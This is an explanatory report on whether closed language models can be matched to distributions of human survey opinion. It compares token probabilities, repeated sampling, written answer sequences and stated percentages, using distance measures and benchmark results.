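# Whether closed language models can be matched to distributions of human opinion without access to their weights

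## Closed models, opinion distributions and how a match is measured

Distributional alignment is the degree to which a language model's answers to a question fall in the same proportions as the answers of a named group of people. It applies to questions on which people disagree and no answer key exists, such as how far to trust the police or which new books look worth reading. Survey researchers would like to test questionnaires on a model before paying for respondents, and some social scientists build simulations in which models stand in for people. Both uses go wrong if the model favours one answer when the public is divided among several.

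Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical survey on whether a city should expand car-free streets. In it, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. Suppose someone asks a chat model the same question 100 times and it answers "expand broadly" 97 times. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they misrepresent the city, because at most 3 of the 100 reflect the views of the half of residents who don't want a broad expansion.

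One remedy is to retrain the model on survey data, which requires access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many of the most widely used models are closed (or "black-box"), meaning that people can use them only through an interface and cannot access the weights, gradients or internal activations. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can match such a model to an opinion distribution (the share of a named population that chooses each answer) without that access. Some of the disagreement is about the models, but a fair amount arises because researchers have different goals, different levels of access and different measures of a match.

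### Three aims, one of them about shares

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) divides the goal of making a model reflect disagreement into three aims, and later work has largely kept the paper's names for them.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Asked about car-free streets, such a model would set out all three positions in one reply, regardless of how many residents hold each.

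A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request. For example, if a user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it reasons faithfully from that priority, even if it would otherwise have answered differently.

A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is. If asked the same question many times, it would favour broad expansion in about half its replies, add exemptions in three in ten and keep the streets as they are in two in ten. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), which means that for question x and group g, the model's probability of giving answer y should be close to the group's.

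This report is about the distributional aim. A model can meet the other aims without meeting this one, since a model that lists three positions every time has no answer frequencies to compare with a human distribution. The aims overlap in practice because most experiments ask for the opinion distribution of a particular group, such as Republicans or Brazilians. The model must then respond to the group's name as well as match the share of the group that holds each opinion.

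Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching a population's shares of opinion is sometimes a bad idea. A model that reproduces opinions in proportion will also reproduce harmful ones. It is unclear whose shares a general-purpose assistant should match, and a company running customer support wants controlled behaviour rather than a faithful sample of the public. These are good reasons not to want a match in every product, but they matter little to someone piloting a survey, who has already chosen a population and wants its actual spread of views, including unpleasant ones.

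The choice of population affects how well a model appears to match human opinion. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures matches the combined population exactly, at 50%, but is wrong about both groups. They present this as a mathematical possibility, not a finding about any real model, but it means that a score against "the public" doesn't show whether a model matches the groups within it.

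### What a user of a closed model can reach

"Closed" covers several degrees of access. With the most limited access, a user can only send text and read the model's reply. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text (usually given as logarithms and called "logprobs" in the documentation). Some providers will also fine-tune a model for a customer. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains and hosts an altered copy without releasing its weights. Other models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, have published weights, so anyone with the hardware can inspect and retrain them. Researchers often run experiments on these models and then draw conclusions about closed ones.

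Large providers now give users less access to their models than they used to. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide from October 2026, users cannot request token probabilities when the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so users get only text from them. It can be turned off in GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, so users can still get token probabilities from those models if they give up the reasoning.

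Apart from any commercial motive, there is a technical difficulty behind this restriction, because token probabilities from a reasoning model would be a poor guide to the spread of its answers. When a model writes a chain of reasoning r before its answer y, its probability of answering y is an average over all the chains it might have written: P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r). The token probability at the end of one reply gives only the last factor, P(y | x, r), for the one chain the model wrote. By then the reasoning has usually settled on an answer, so this probability will be near 0 or 1 even if a second attempt would have produced a different answer.

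OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it closed it to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop taking new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear in a good deal of the research, on 14 January 2027.

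Google, by contrast, offered token probabilities for a while but later withdrew them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025 and declared that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quoted an error message refusing the request for Gemini 3 and 3.1. In another, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that it was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Neither thread covers Gemini 4. Google is the more permissive provider on fine-tuning. Google Cloud still lets customers tune Gemini models on labelled examples, on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, or by reinforcement learning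 against a score they define.

Anthropic offers users the fewest options. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities, returning the field empty, and gives exactly one answer per call. Users also cannot adjust the spread of answers through temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is, because Claude 4.7 and later models reject values below 1 and the interface caps higher values at 1. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

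Methods described as suitable for black-box or closed models often need token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, test their method on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and say they picked interfaces that return token probabilities. OpenAI will have switched off both GPT models by mid-January 2027. In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) report token-probability results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 but none for the two Anthropic models on the same leaderboard. A method that needs token probabilities may be sound but unusable on the strongest closed models. The stricter test is whether outsiders can match a model to opinion distributions using only its text output.

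### Four ways to read a distribution from a model

A survey gives a distribution because many people answer it. A model is a single system, but researchers have found four ways to get a distribution from it.

The oldest method uses token probabilities. The researcher writes the question as multiple choice, ends the prompt where the letter of the answer should come, and looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Dividing each by their sum gives shares that add to one. The method is appealing because it takes a single call and involves no sampling error. However, interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, so an answer outside that list counts as zero. The researcher also has to pool variants such as "yes" and "Yes". The values can shift between identical calls, so Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) averaged over ten calls when they used the top ten candidates from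 GPT-3.5 in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*.

Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output. The researcher asks the same question n times in separate conversations, throws out replies that choose none of the options, and counts the rest. If the model gives an answer with true probability p, the standard error of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an answer with a share of one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 calls, 9 with 30, 5 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many calls for each question and each group. Small samples can also miss rare answers entirely. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be absent from 60% of ten-call samples and 21% of thirty-call samples.

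Some interfaces let the user set the temperature, which changes the distribution of sampled answers. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. High temperatures flatten the distribution, while temperatures near zero put nearly all the probability on the most likely token. Temperature doesn't change the order of the options at that step, so it can help when a model ranks them correctly but puts too much probability on the top ones, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. Pavlovic and Poesio tested different temperatures on three datasets in which several people had labelled each text for offensive or abusive language. On the dataset with the most disagreement, GPT-3.5's sampled answers were somewhat closer to the distribution of human labels at a temperature of 2 than at one near zero (an average total variation distance, defined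 below, of 0.22 against 0.26). On a dataset where people mostly agreed, the higher temperature made the match slightly worse.

Meister and colleagues also had models generate a whole sample in a single reply. The prompt describes the group and asks for a sequence of 30 answers, the model writes a string such as ABBBAABD..., and the researcher tallies the letters. This is much cheaper than making 30 separate calls. But the answers are not independent draws, because the model generates each one based on those before it. It can choose later answers that balance the sequence, or fall into a pattern, so the error formula for separate calls does not strictly apply. The method can also only measure shares in steps of one thirtieth.

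The last way is to ask the model directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer. For a question with four options, it might write 25%, 20%, 45% and 10%. Researchers don't have to sample or tally answers, and the method works through any interface.

Repeated sampling estimates a model's answering distribution, which is how often it gives each answer when someone simply asks it the question. Token probabilities measure the same distribution for a model that answers at once without reasoning. The percentages that a model writes on request are its stated distribution, which many papers call the verbalized distribution. The two can differ, and Liu and colleagues find that they often differ even on which answer is the most common. The written sequence of 30 answers doesn't fit cleanly into either category, because the model is imitating repeated sampling within one text.

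The method for reading the distribution is also chosen separately from the content of the prompt. Meister and colleagues test each method with no mention of any group, with a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a person or group with stated characteristics), and with a persona prompt followed by five similar questions and the group's true shares on each. Because the last setting supplies real survey data about the group, a good score there shows less about the information the model already contained and more about what it can infer from similar questions.

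### Measuring the distance

With human shares p and model shares q in hand, the most common measure is the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

The distance between two distributions runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A value of 0.40 means that 40 in every hundred respondents would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. Meister and colleagues use the average distance over questions and groups as their measure of distributional alignment, where lower is better.

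Total variation ignores the order of the answers. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", it penalises a model as much for confusing the two ends as for confusing neighbouring answers. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying the probability mass moved by the distance it moves along the scale, and taking the minimum total needed to turn one distribution into the other. For N answers one step apart, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions. Dividing by N − 1, the length of the scale, puts it between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues subtract this normalised distance from 1 and average over questions, so higher alignment scores are better. The measure needs ordered answers and has no natural meaning for a question like "Which of these four problems worries you most?"

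The Jensen-Shannon distance, from information theory, is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose, which chat models often do. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averages the two results. Its square root is a proper distance, which runs from 0 to 1 when the logarithms are base 2. Like total variation, it does not depend on the order of the answers.

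These measures can rank two candidates differently. Suppose people answer a question on a four-step scale with shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A model gives shares of 0.90, 0.10, 0 and 0. A uniform guess, which uses no information about the question, gives 0.25 to each answer.

| Distance from the human shares | Model | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon (base 2) | 0.42 | 0.31 |
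| Wasserstein, in steps | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Wasserstein, normalised | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The model is further from the human distribution than the guess by total variation, but closer by Wasserstein distance. Total variation is ½(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.40 for the model and ½(0.25 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.30 for the guess. For Wasserstein distance, the cumulative human shares after the first three answers are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The model's are 0.90, 1 and 1, so the gaps are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, which sum to 0.65. The guess has 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, with gaps of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which sum to 0.75. The guess misplaces fewer people than the model, 30 in a hundred against 40, but it misplaces them by 2.5 steps on average, against about 1.6 for the model. Neither result is wrong. The model's kind of error is tolerable for estimating average support for a policy, but not for finding out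 whether a dissenting minority exists, because the model gives the last two answers no share at all.

The example also shows why a score means little on its own. On the scale that Liu and colleagues use, this model would get about 0.78 out of 1, which sounds good even though the model never gives two of the four answers. Two reference points make such a score easier to interpret.

The uniform guess, which gives every answer an equal share, is the lower baseline. A method that cannot beat it is no more accurate than a guess a user could write down without a model. Across the questions and groups in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, the uniform guess has an average total variation of 0.363, but the distance is smaller where people are more evenly divided. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely each matched the stated distribution of OLMo-3.1-32B, a model with published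 weights. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents had spread their answers nearly evenly, so any flat distribution would have scored well against them. Detecting this requires computing the uniform guess's score separately for each population.

The upper reference point is the human resampling floor, which is the distance that chance leaves between a finite sample from the true human distribution and the distribution itself. Meister and colleagues put the average distance at 0.115 for 30 draws. A model that writes 30 answers can hardly be expected to do better, and a system scoring 0.24 on their benchmark is about halfway between a baseline with no information about opinion and the accuracy of a sample of 30 real people. In the four-step example above, the expected distance is about 0.11 with 30 draws, 0.06 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000.

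The same arithmetic applies to the survey, because its "true" shares are estimates from a sample, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. More narrowly defined groups have fewer respondents. If a subgroup has only 100, its published shares are likely to be off by about 0.06, and two methods whose scores differ by 0.02 on that subgroup may be equally accurate. Few leaderboards show this uncertainty alongside the model's.

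### The surveys

Most of the evidence comes from a few sources. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues assembled OpinionQA in 2023 from multiple-choice questions in the American Trends Panel, a recurring Pew Research Center survey of US adults. The questions cover topics from science and politics to personal relationships, and answers can be compared by party, sex, race and other traits. Meister and colleagues drew 100 questions from a 500-question subset on which groups often disagree, and compared models with six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black respondents and White respondents.

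GlobalOpinionQA, from Esin Durmus and colleagues in the same year, does something similar across countries. It combines questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. Other researchers use the World Values Survey directly. Liu and colleagues, for example, use its data from 66 countries and regions. Some of the questions are the same, so good results on both GlobalOpinionQA and the World Values Survey are not two independent successes.

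These are all published surveys on political and social matters, and a model's training data may have included reports of their results. Partly to cover a non-political topic, Meister and colleagues added their own dataset, in which 346 people rated how likely they would be to read each of 26 books, out of 235 that The New York Times had picked as the best of two decades. The study's averages, including the 0.363 for the uniform guess, combine this dataset with the two opinion datasets.

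### Why chat models crowd onto one answer

The 97 identical replies in the opening example are only slightly exaggerated for clarity. Sorensen and colleagues trace the tendency to repeat one answer to the difference between the two stages of chat model training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The penalty for each token is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If writers follow a question with answer k in a share pₖ of cases, the average penalty is −Σ pₖ log qₖ. This is smallest when qₖ equals pₖ for every answer, meaning that the model gives each answer as often as the writers do. Sorensen and colleagues add that the argument holds only approximately, because of overfitting and hints in the surrounding text. The proportions are also those of the people who wrote the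 text, not of any country's population.

The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, on a reward that represents what human raters prefer. In the standard formulation, the model maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to qₖ · exp(rₖ/β), where qₖ is the old probability and rₖ the reward. If the old probabilities are the human shares from the four-step example and the first answer's reward is 2β higher than the others', its probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling, and rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A mild average preference for the first answer is enough to cause this, even if no rater dislikes the others.

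Real training never reaches this optimum exactly, and a developer could design a reward that favours variety. But the ordinary reward has no term for how many people hold a view. Sorensen and colleagues object that it fits the model to an average preference and so treats disagreement among people as noise.

The first evidence came from models that are now outdated. According to Sorensen and colleagues, Santurkar's group compared GPT-3 and Jurassic models, before and after post-training, with Americans' answers in OpinionQA and found that the post-trained versions were further from the human distribution. Durmus's group looked only at post-trained models and found that they concentrated probability on a few answers where human responses were more spread out. Sorensen and colleagues then compared three model families before and after post-training. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon distance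 from the US distribution rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. The distances from Japan, Germany and human answers to a personality questionnaire also grew.

The one exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where the post-trained model came closer (0.44 against 0.60). Sorensen and colleagues advise caution with all their GPT-3 figures, because OpenAI had replaced the original models and nobody outside the company could be sure which version the post-trained model came from. They describe their results as initial support for a hypothesis, which seems about right given that they tested a handful of mostly small models.

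In the same paper, the American and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart on these questions. Even before post-training, the models were further from Americans than the Japanese were, and afterwards the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma were about twice as far. Post-training made a poor match worse, so undoing its effects, if an outsider could do that, would not by itself reproduce a particular country's opinion distribution.

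More recent models still concentrate their answers. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of answers to the World Values Survey, which is zero when every answer is the same and grows as answers spread out. It averaged 0.766 for the human respondents and lay between 0.17 and 0.51 for the token probabilities of three much larger models with published weights, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. All three had been through post-training, and the paper doesn't compare them with their versions from before it. The case that post-training causes the narrowing therefore still rests mainly on the older comparisons and on the argument from the training objective.

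## The case for asking the model to state the distribution

Post-training narrows the answers a model gives when asked for its view, but the model may still hold plenty of information about what other people think. Its pretraining text included poll reports, news stories about polls and a vast number of arguments between people, and post-training then trained it to answer factual questions helpfully. "Do you trust the police?" prompts the assistant to pick one answer, while "What percentage of Republicans trust the police a great deal?" is a factual question whose answer is a number. On this view, researchers who relied on token probabilities or repeated sampling measured the assistant's tendency to settle on one answer and mistook it for a lack of information about the public.

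The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same models before and after post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this for three models with published weights, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. The researchers tested each model in two ways: they had it answer as individual respondents and tallied the answers, or they had it estimate the percentages directly. For the larger of two OLMo models, post-training raised the average total variation distance from the survey results from 0.274 to 0.427 when the model answered as individuals, but lowered it from 0.223 to 0.185 when the model estimated percentages. A uniform guess scored 0.271. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, while the smaller OLMo model's estimates were slightly worse than the uniform guess both before and after post-training.

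Meister and colleagues had already found a similar gap in a simpler setting. A model could state the odds of a biased coin, but its token probabilities were far from those odds. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states the problem in its title.

### Writing the prompt

The simplest version contains a question, its options and a request for percentages. Here is one on driverless cars, adapted from a survey question that Meister and colleagues used in their instructions to human participants:

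> If driverless cars become common, what will happen to the number of people hurt or killed on the roads? A: it will fall. B: it will rise. C: it will stay about the same. Estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. Reply only with a JSON object that gives one number for each letter. The numbers must add up to 100.

JSON is a plain-text format that software can read, so the user can collect thousands of replies without copying them by hand. Models sometimes return figures that don't add up to 100, and the usual remedy is to rescale them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, also asked each question three times and averaged the replies. The prompt above omits sample figures, which Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided because a model may drift towards any numbers in the prompt.

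This version doesn't say which people, so the second version replaces "people" with a group, such as "Americans aged 18 to 29". Meister and colleagues asked the model to simulate an answer from the group. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, described the respondents and asked the model what percentage had chosen each option in the actual survey, using its own knowledge and no web search. Their wording makes it clearer that the user wants a fact about a population.

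The third version puts real survey results before the question:

> Here is how Americans aged 18 to 29 answered some similar questions. When asked how much they had heard about driverless vehicles, 69% said a lot, 17% said a little, and 13% said nothing. When asked whether many professional drivers will lose their jobs, 78% said this was likely and 22% said it was not likely.

Three more questions would follow in the same form, and then the target question. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. To choose the five examples, Meister and colleagues used software to find the ten questions closest in meaning to the target, then kept the five whose answer distributions were most distinct. Surveys often contain near-duplicate questions, and without the second step a model could score well by copying the answer to one of them.

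### The 2024 benchmark

Meister and colleagues tested five models that are now outdated: GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. Besides the OpinionQA questions, they used 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions that showed strong disagreement between countries, and book ratings they had collected themselves, split by party and by sex. The table gives the average total variation across the three datasets for prompts that name the group, with or without five examples. The uniform guess scores 0.363.

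| Model | Stated percentages | Written sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

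Every model did best when it stated percentages. GPT-4's stated percentages were much more accurate than a guess that ignores the question, while its token probabilities were much less accurate than that guess. A researcher who had looked only at the token probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 was useless for matching distributions of human opinion.

The last column shows whether the token probabilities were merely overconfident. For each dataset and type of prompt, Meister and colleagues picked the temperature that brought the probabilities closest to the human answers, which a real user could not do without already having those answers. Even then, GPT-4's token probabilities only reached 0.273. For GPT-3.5, the adjustment closed nearly the whole gap, so its problem seems to have been overconfidence.

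The averages conceal a large difference between politics and books. The next table shows stated percentages only.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, no group | 0.400 | 0.452 | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| OpinionQA, group name | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.381 |
| OpinionQA, group name and examples | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.381 |
| Books, no group | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.223 |
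| Books, group name | 0.248 | 0.285 | 0.257 | 0.223 |
| Books, group name and examples | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.223 |

On the political questions, all five models did worse than the uniform guess until the prompt named a group. This is partly unavoidable, because the benchmark uses questions on which groups disagree, and no single distribution can fit both Democrats and Republicans. Naming the group roughly halved the error for these three models. The examples then helped Claude 3 Opus a lot but barely helped GPT-4. With examples, Opus's error was 0.146, almost as low as the 0.136 expected from a random sample of 30 real group members.

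On the questions about books, naming the group made all five models less accurate, which Meister and colleagues attribute to stereotypes. When a prompt named Democrats, the models predicted on average that 13% would be "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25% "very likely", but the real figures were 33% and 12%. Real examples corrected much of this, but the three models in the table still did barely better than the uniform guess. The good overall scores therefore come from the political and cultural questions, which are also the ones journalists and pollsters write about most.

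Meister and colleagues also gave the task to crowd workers, who saw the same prompts for OpinionQA and the books. The workers scored 0.250, worse than GPT-4 (0.204) and Claude 3 Opus (0.219) on the same two datasets. They weren't representative of the public (73% of those who answered the political questions were Democrats), but people who estimated their own group's opinions were not significantly more accurate than outsiders. Meister and colleagues don't find the comparison encouraging. People are poor judges of what their political opponents think, so outscoring them doesn't show that a model's estimates could replace a survey.

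### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly took stated percentages as the default. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic choices as well as surveys, and used stated percentages for every post-trained model after finding that they consistently beat token probabilities. Their score is

S = 100 · (1 − TV(model) / TV(uniform guess))

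where 100 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than the uniform guess and negative scores are worse. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 and GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Ten models scored below zero. Letting Claude reason before answering didn't help (39.5). Across models, the score rose almost in step with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.94. That is what one would expect if stating a distribution is mainly a matter of knowledge.

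Newer closed models did better on narrower material. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, with no examples in the prompt, had an average total variation of 0.142 on the economic questions, compared with 0.271 for the uniform guess. That is a score of about 48 by the SimBench formula. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers tasks from behavioural science, found that most general-purpose models were closer to people when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled them repeatedly. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to be closer when sampled.

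*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to estimate how a group would answer a policy question. One asked the model once for the group's distribution of answers, and the other asked it 20 times to answer as a member of the group. The comparison covered 84 questions from a large US election study and 20 groups defined by ideology, sex and race. Asking for the distribution came closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 question-group pairs, with a twentieth of the calls.

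All of these surveys were public before the newest models finished training, so some of the accuracy could come from memory. To address this, Bang and colleagues, in a paper dated 1 December 2026, gave sixteen models 250 questions from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after developers had trained every model in the study, along with 961 older questions. They also replaced abstract distances with a unit that survey researchers can use. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people from the population. If θₖ is the true share choosing answer k, one random respondent has an expected squared error of V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ), and n respondents have V/n. If the model's average squared error is G, its worth is r = V/G, with V and G both averaged over many questions.

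| Source of the estimate | Worth on older questions | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.7 | 32.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |

On a question that splits the public 60 to 40, an estimate worth 23 respondents has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and one worth 49 has an error of about 7. That is accurate enough to distinguish a lopsided question from a close one, but not to tell which side of a close question is ahead.

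The new polls rule out simple recall as the main explanation, because nobody had published the answers. The models must have inferred them from how similar people answer similar questions. Scores are higher on the new polls mainly because most of them came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. Recall probably matters for some surveys. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and heavily cited US study, and between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes.

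The errors are also very uneven. On half of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 59 or more respondents, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error. Users can't tell from a stated distribution whether a question belongs to that tenth.

### What real results add to the prompt

A user who already has some survey data can get considerably better estimates by putting it in the prompt. Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from weekly polls by YouGov and *The Economist*. They randomly split each week's poll in half, put published results from one half in the prompt and asked about the other half. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were worth 31 respondents with no results in the prompt, 38 with three, 45 with ten and 50 with half of the poll, which was 29 questions on average. All thirteen models tested improved.

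The source of the results mattered more than how recent they were. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents without any results, 31 with results from other pollsters that same week, 33 with the previous week's poll and 54 with the other half of the same poll. Much of the gain came from sets of parallel questions, such as favourability ratings for a list of politicians. When the prompt included another question from the same set, the model's worth rose from 23 respondents to 125, compared with a gain of 28% on the remaining questions. Some of the improvement may be specific to the pollster, because results from one poll share its sample and methods, and a model given half of them can pick up both.

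The same approach works for subgroups such as women or Trump voters. With no survey data in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 27 members of the group. With the real result for the whole population in the prompt, they matched a poll of 163. Using the population result unchanged as the estimate for every group matched a poll of only 15. Most of the gain comes from adding the model's predicted gap between the group and the public to the real public figure, which on its own matches a poll of 116.

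Examples do not help in every study. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to state distributions for World Values Survey questions. For Germany, GPT-5 scored 0.913 when the prompt named the country and 0.898 when it also included five real German results (higher is better). Four of the other seven models also got worse. For China, the examples helped seven of the eight. When the whole prompt for Germany was in German, the examples helped all eight, so the English-language result may have more to do with the prompt than with the data. These differences are small, and five loosely related questions from a broad survey of values may give a model much less information than a parallel question from the same poll.

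### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A related technique is popular for making text less repetitive. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the repetition to post-training on the preferences of human raters, who tend to favour familiar-sounding text. To reduce it, they ask the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. The version of the prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) asks for a set number of responses, sampled at random from the full distribution, with an estimated probability between 0 and 1 for each.

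When a user asks a model for several responses with their probabilities, each number is the estimated probability that the model would write that response to the prompt. It isn't an estimate of public opinion, because the prompt mentions no population. Asked about car-free streets, a model could return five well-argued positions with plausible probabilities that have nothing to do with how many residents hold each one. A user could ask instead for the share of residents who would give each answer. That would be an ordinary request for stated percentages, except that the options are left open, which could be useful when a survey question has no fixed list of answers.

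Later tests of the technique measured variety and quality. *Creative Priming* (2026) found that the technique produced more varied text than a rival method on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, although the judged quality of GPT-5.4's text fell from 89.7 to 85.2. In that test, the models were prompted to give unlikely responses from the tail of their distribution, which is sensible for fiction but would over-represent rare opinions by design. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) counted how many of a question's valid answers a model produced, and found that the technique did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. Neither test compared the probabilities with a survey. Under Wu and Bodhwani's rules for classifying research, variety is not evidence of distributional pluralism unless frequencies are also compared.

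A general instruction to "reflect diverse views" has the same weakness in a stronger form, because it contains no numbers. A model could satisfy it by listing every position in every reply, which meets the Overton aim but not the distributional one. In an example from *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), an existing method generated varied comments from several ideological perspectives, but the combined prediction still leaned too heavily towards one answer. This is only one example, and a proper comparison would test the instruction on its own against real surveys. Still, there is no obvious reason why the instruction should move a model towards 50, 30 and 20% rather than any other split.

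### Where stated percentages fail

The clearest counterexample is GPT-3.5, which matched annotators better when its answers were sampled than when it stated the distribution. Pavlovic and Poesio asked it what share of annotators would call a text offensive or abusive, and compared this with sampling its own yes-or-no answer ten times. On texts about Brexit, the average total variation distance from the annotators' distribution was 0.36 for the stated shares and about 0.13 for the sampled answers. Sampling was also more accurate on the other two datasets. The stated shares did worse mainly because annotators were often unanimous, and the model spread its estimates too widely on those texts.

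The result probably exaggerates a real problem. Each Brexit text had only six annotators. If 90% of people would find a text inoffensive, six random annotators will all agree more than half the time, and a model that correctly states 90% will be marked wrong by 10 points. GPT-3.5 is also the weakest model in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini had a milder version of the fault. Gong and colleagues found that its stated distributions were slightly too wide, while its simulated individuals were too alike, an error about ten times as large.

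Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where opinion is widely spread. Post-training is therefore likely to help least on the questions that matter most to a user who wants to represent disagreement.

Naming a demographic group in the prompt helps less reliably than the OpinionQA results suggest. Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on three surveys and confirmed that stated percentages were generally the closest to human answers. But naming a group raised the leading models' average score only from 80.1 to 81.1 out of 100, and sometimes made the match worse. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, because Meister and colleagues selected questions on which groups disagree and Kambhatla and colleagues mostly did not. If men and women answer a question alike, mentioning sex can't improve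 the match much and may introduce a stereotype.

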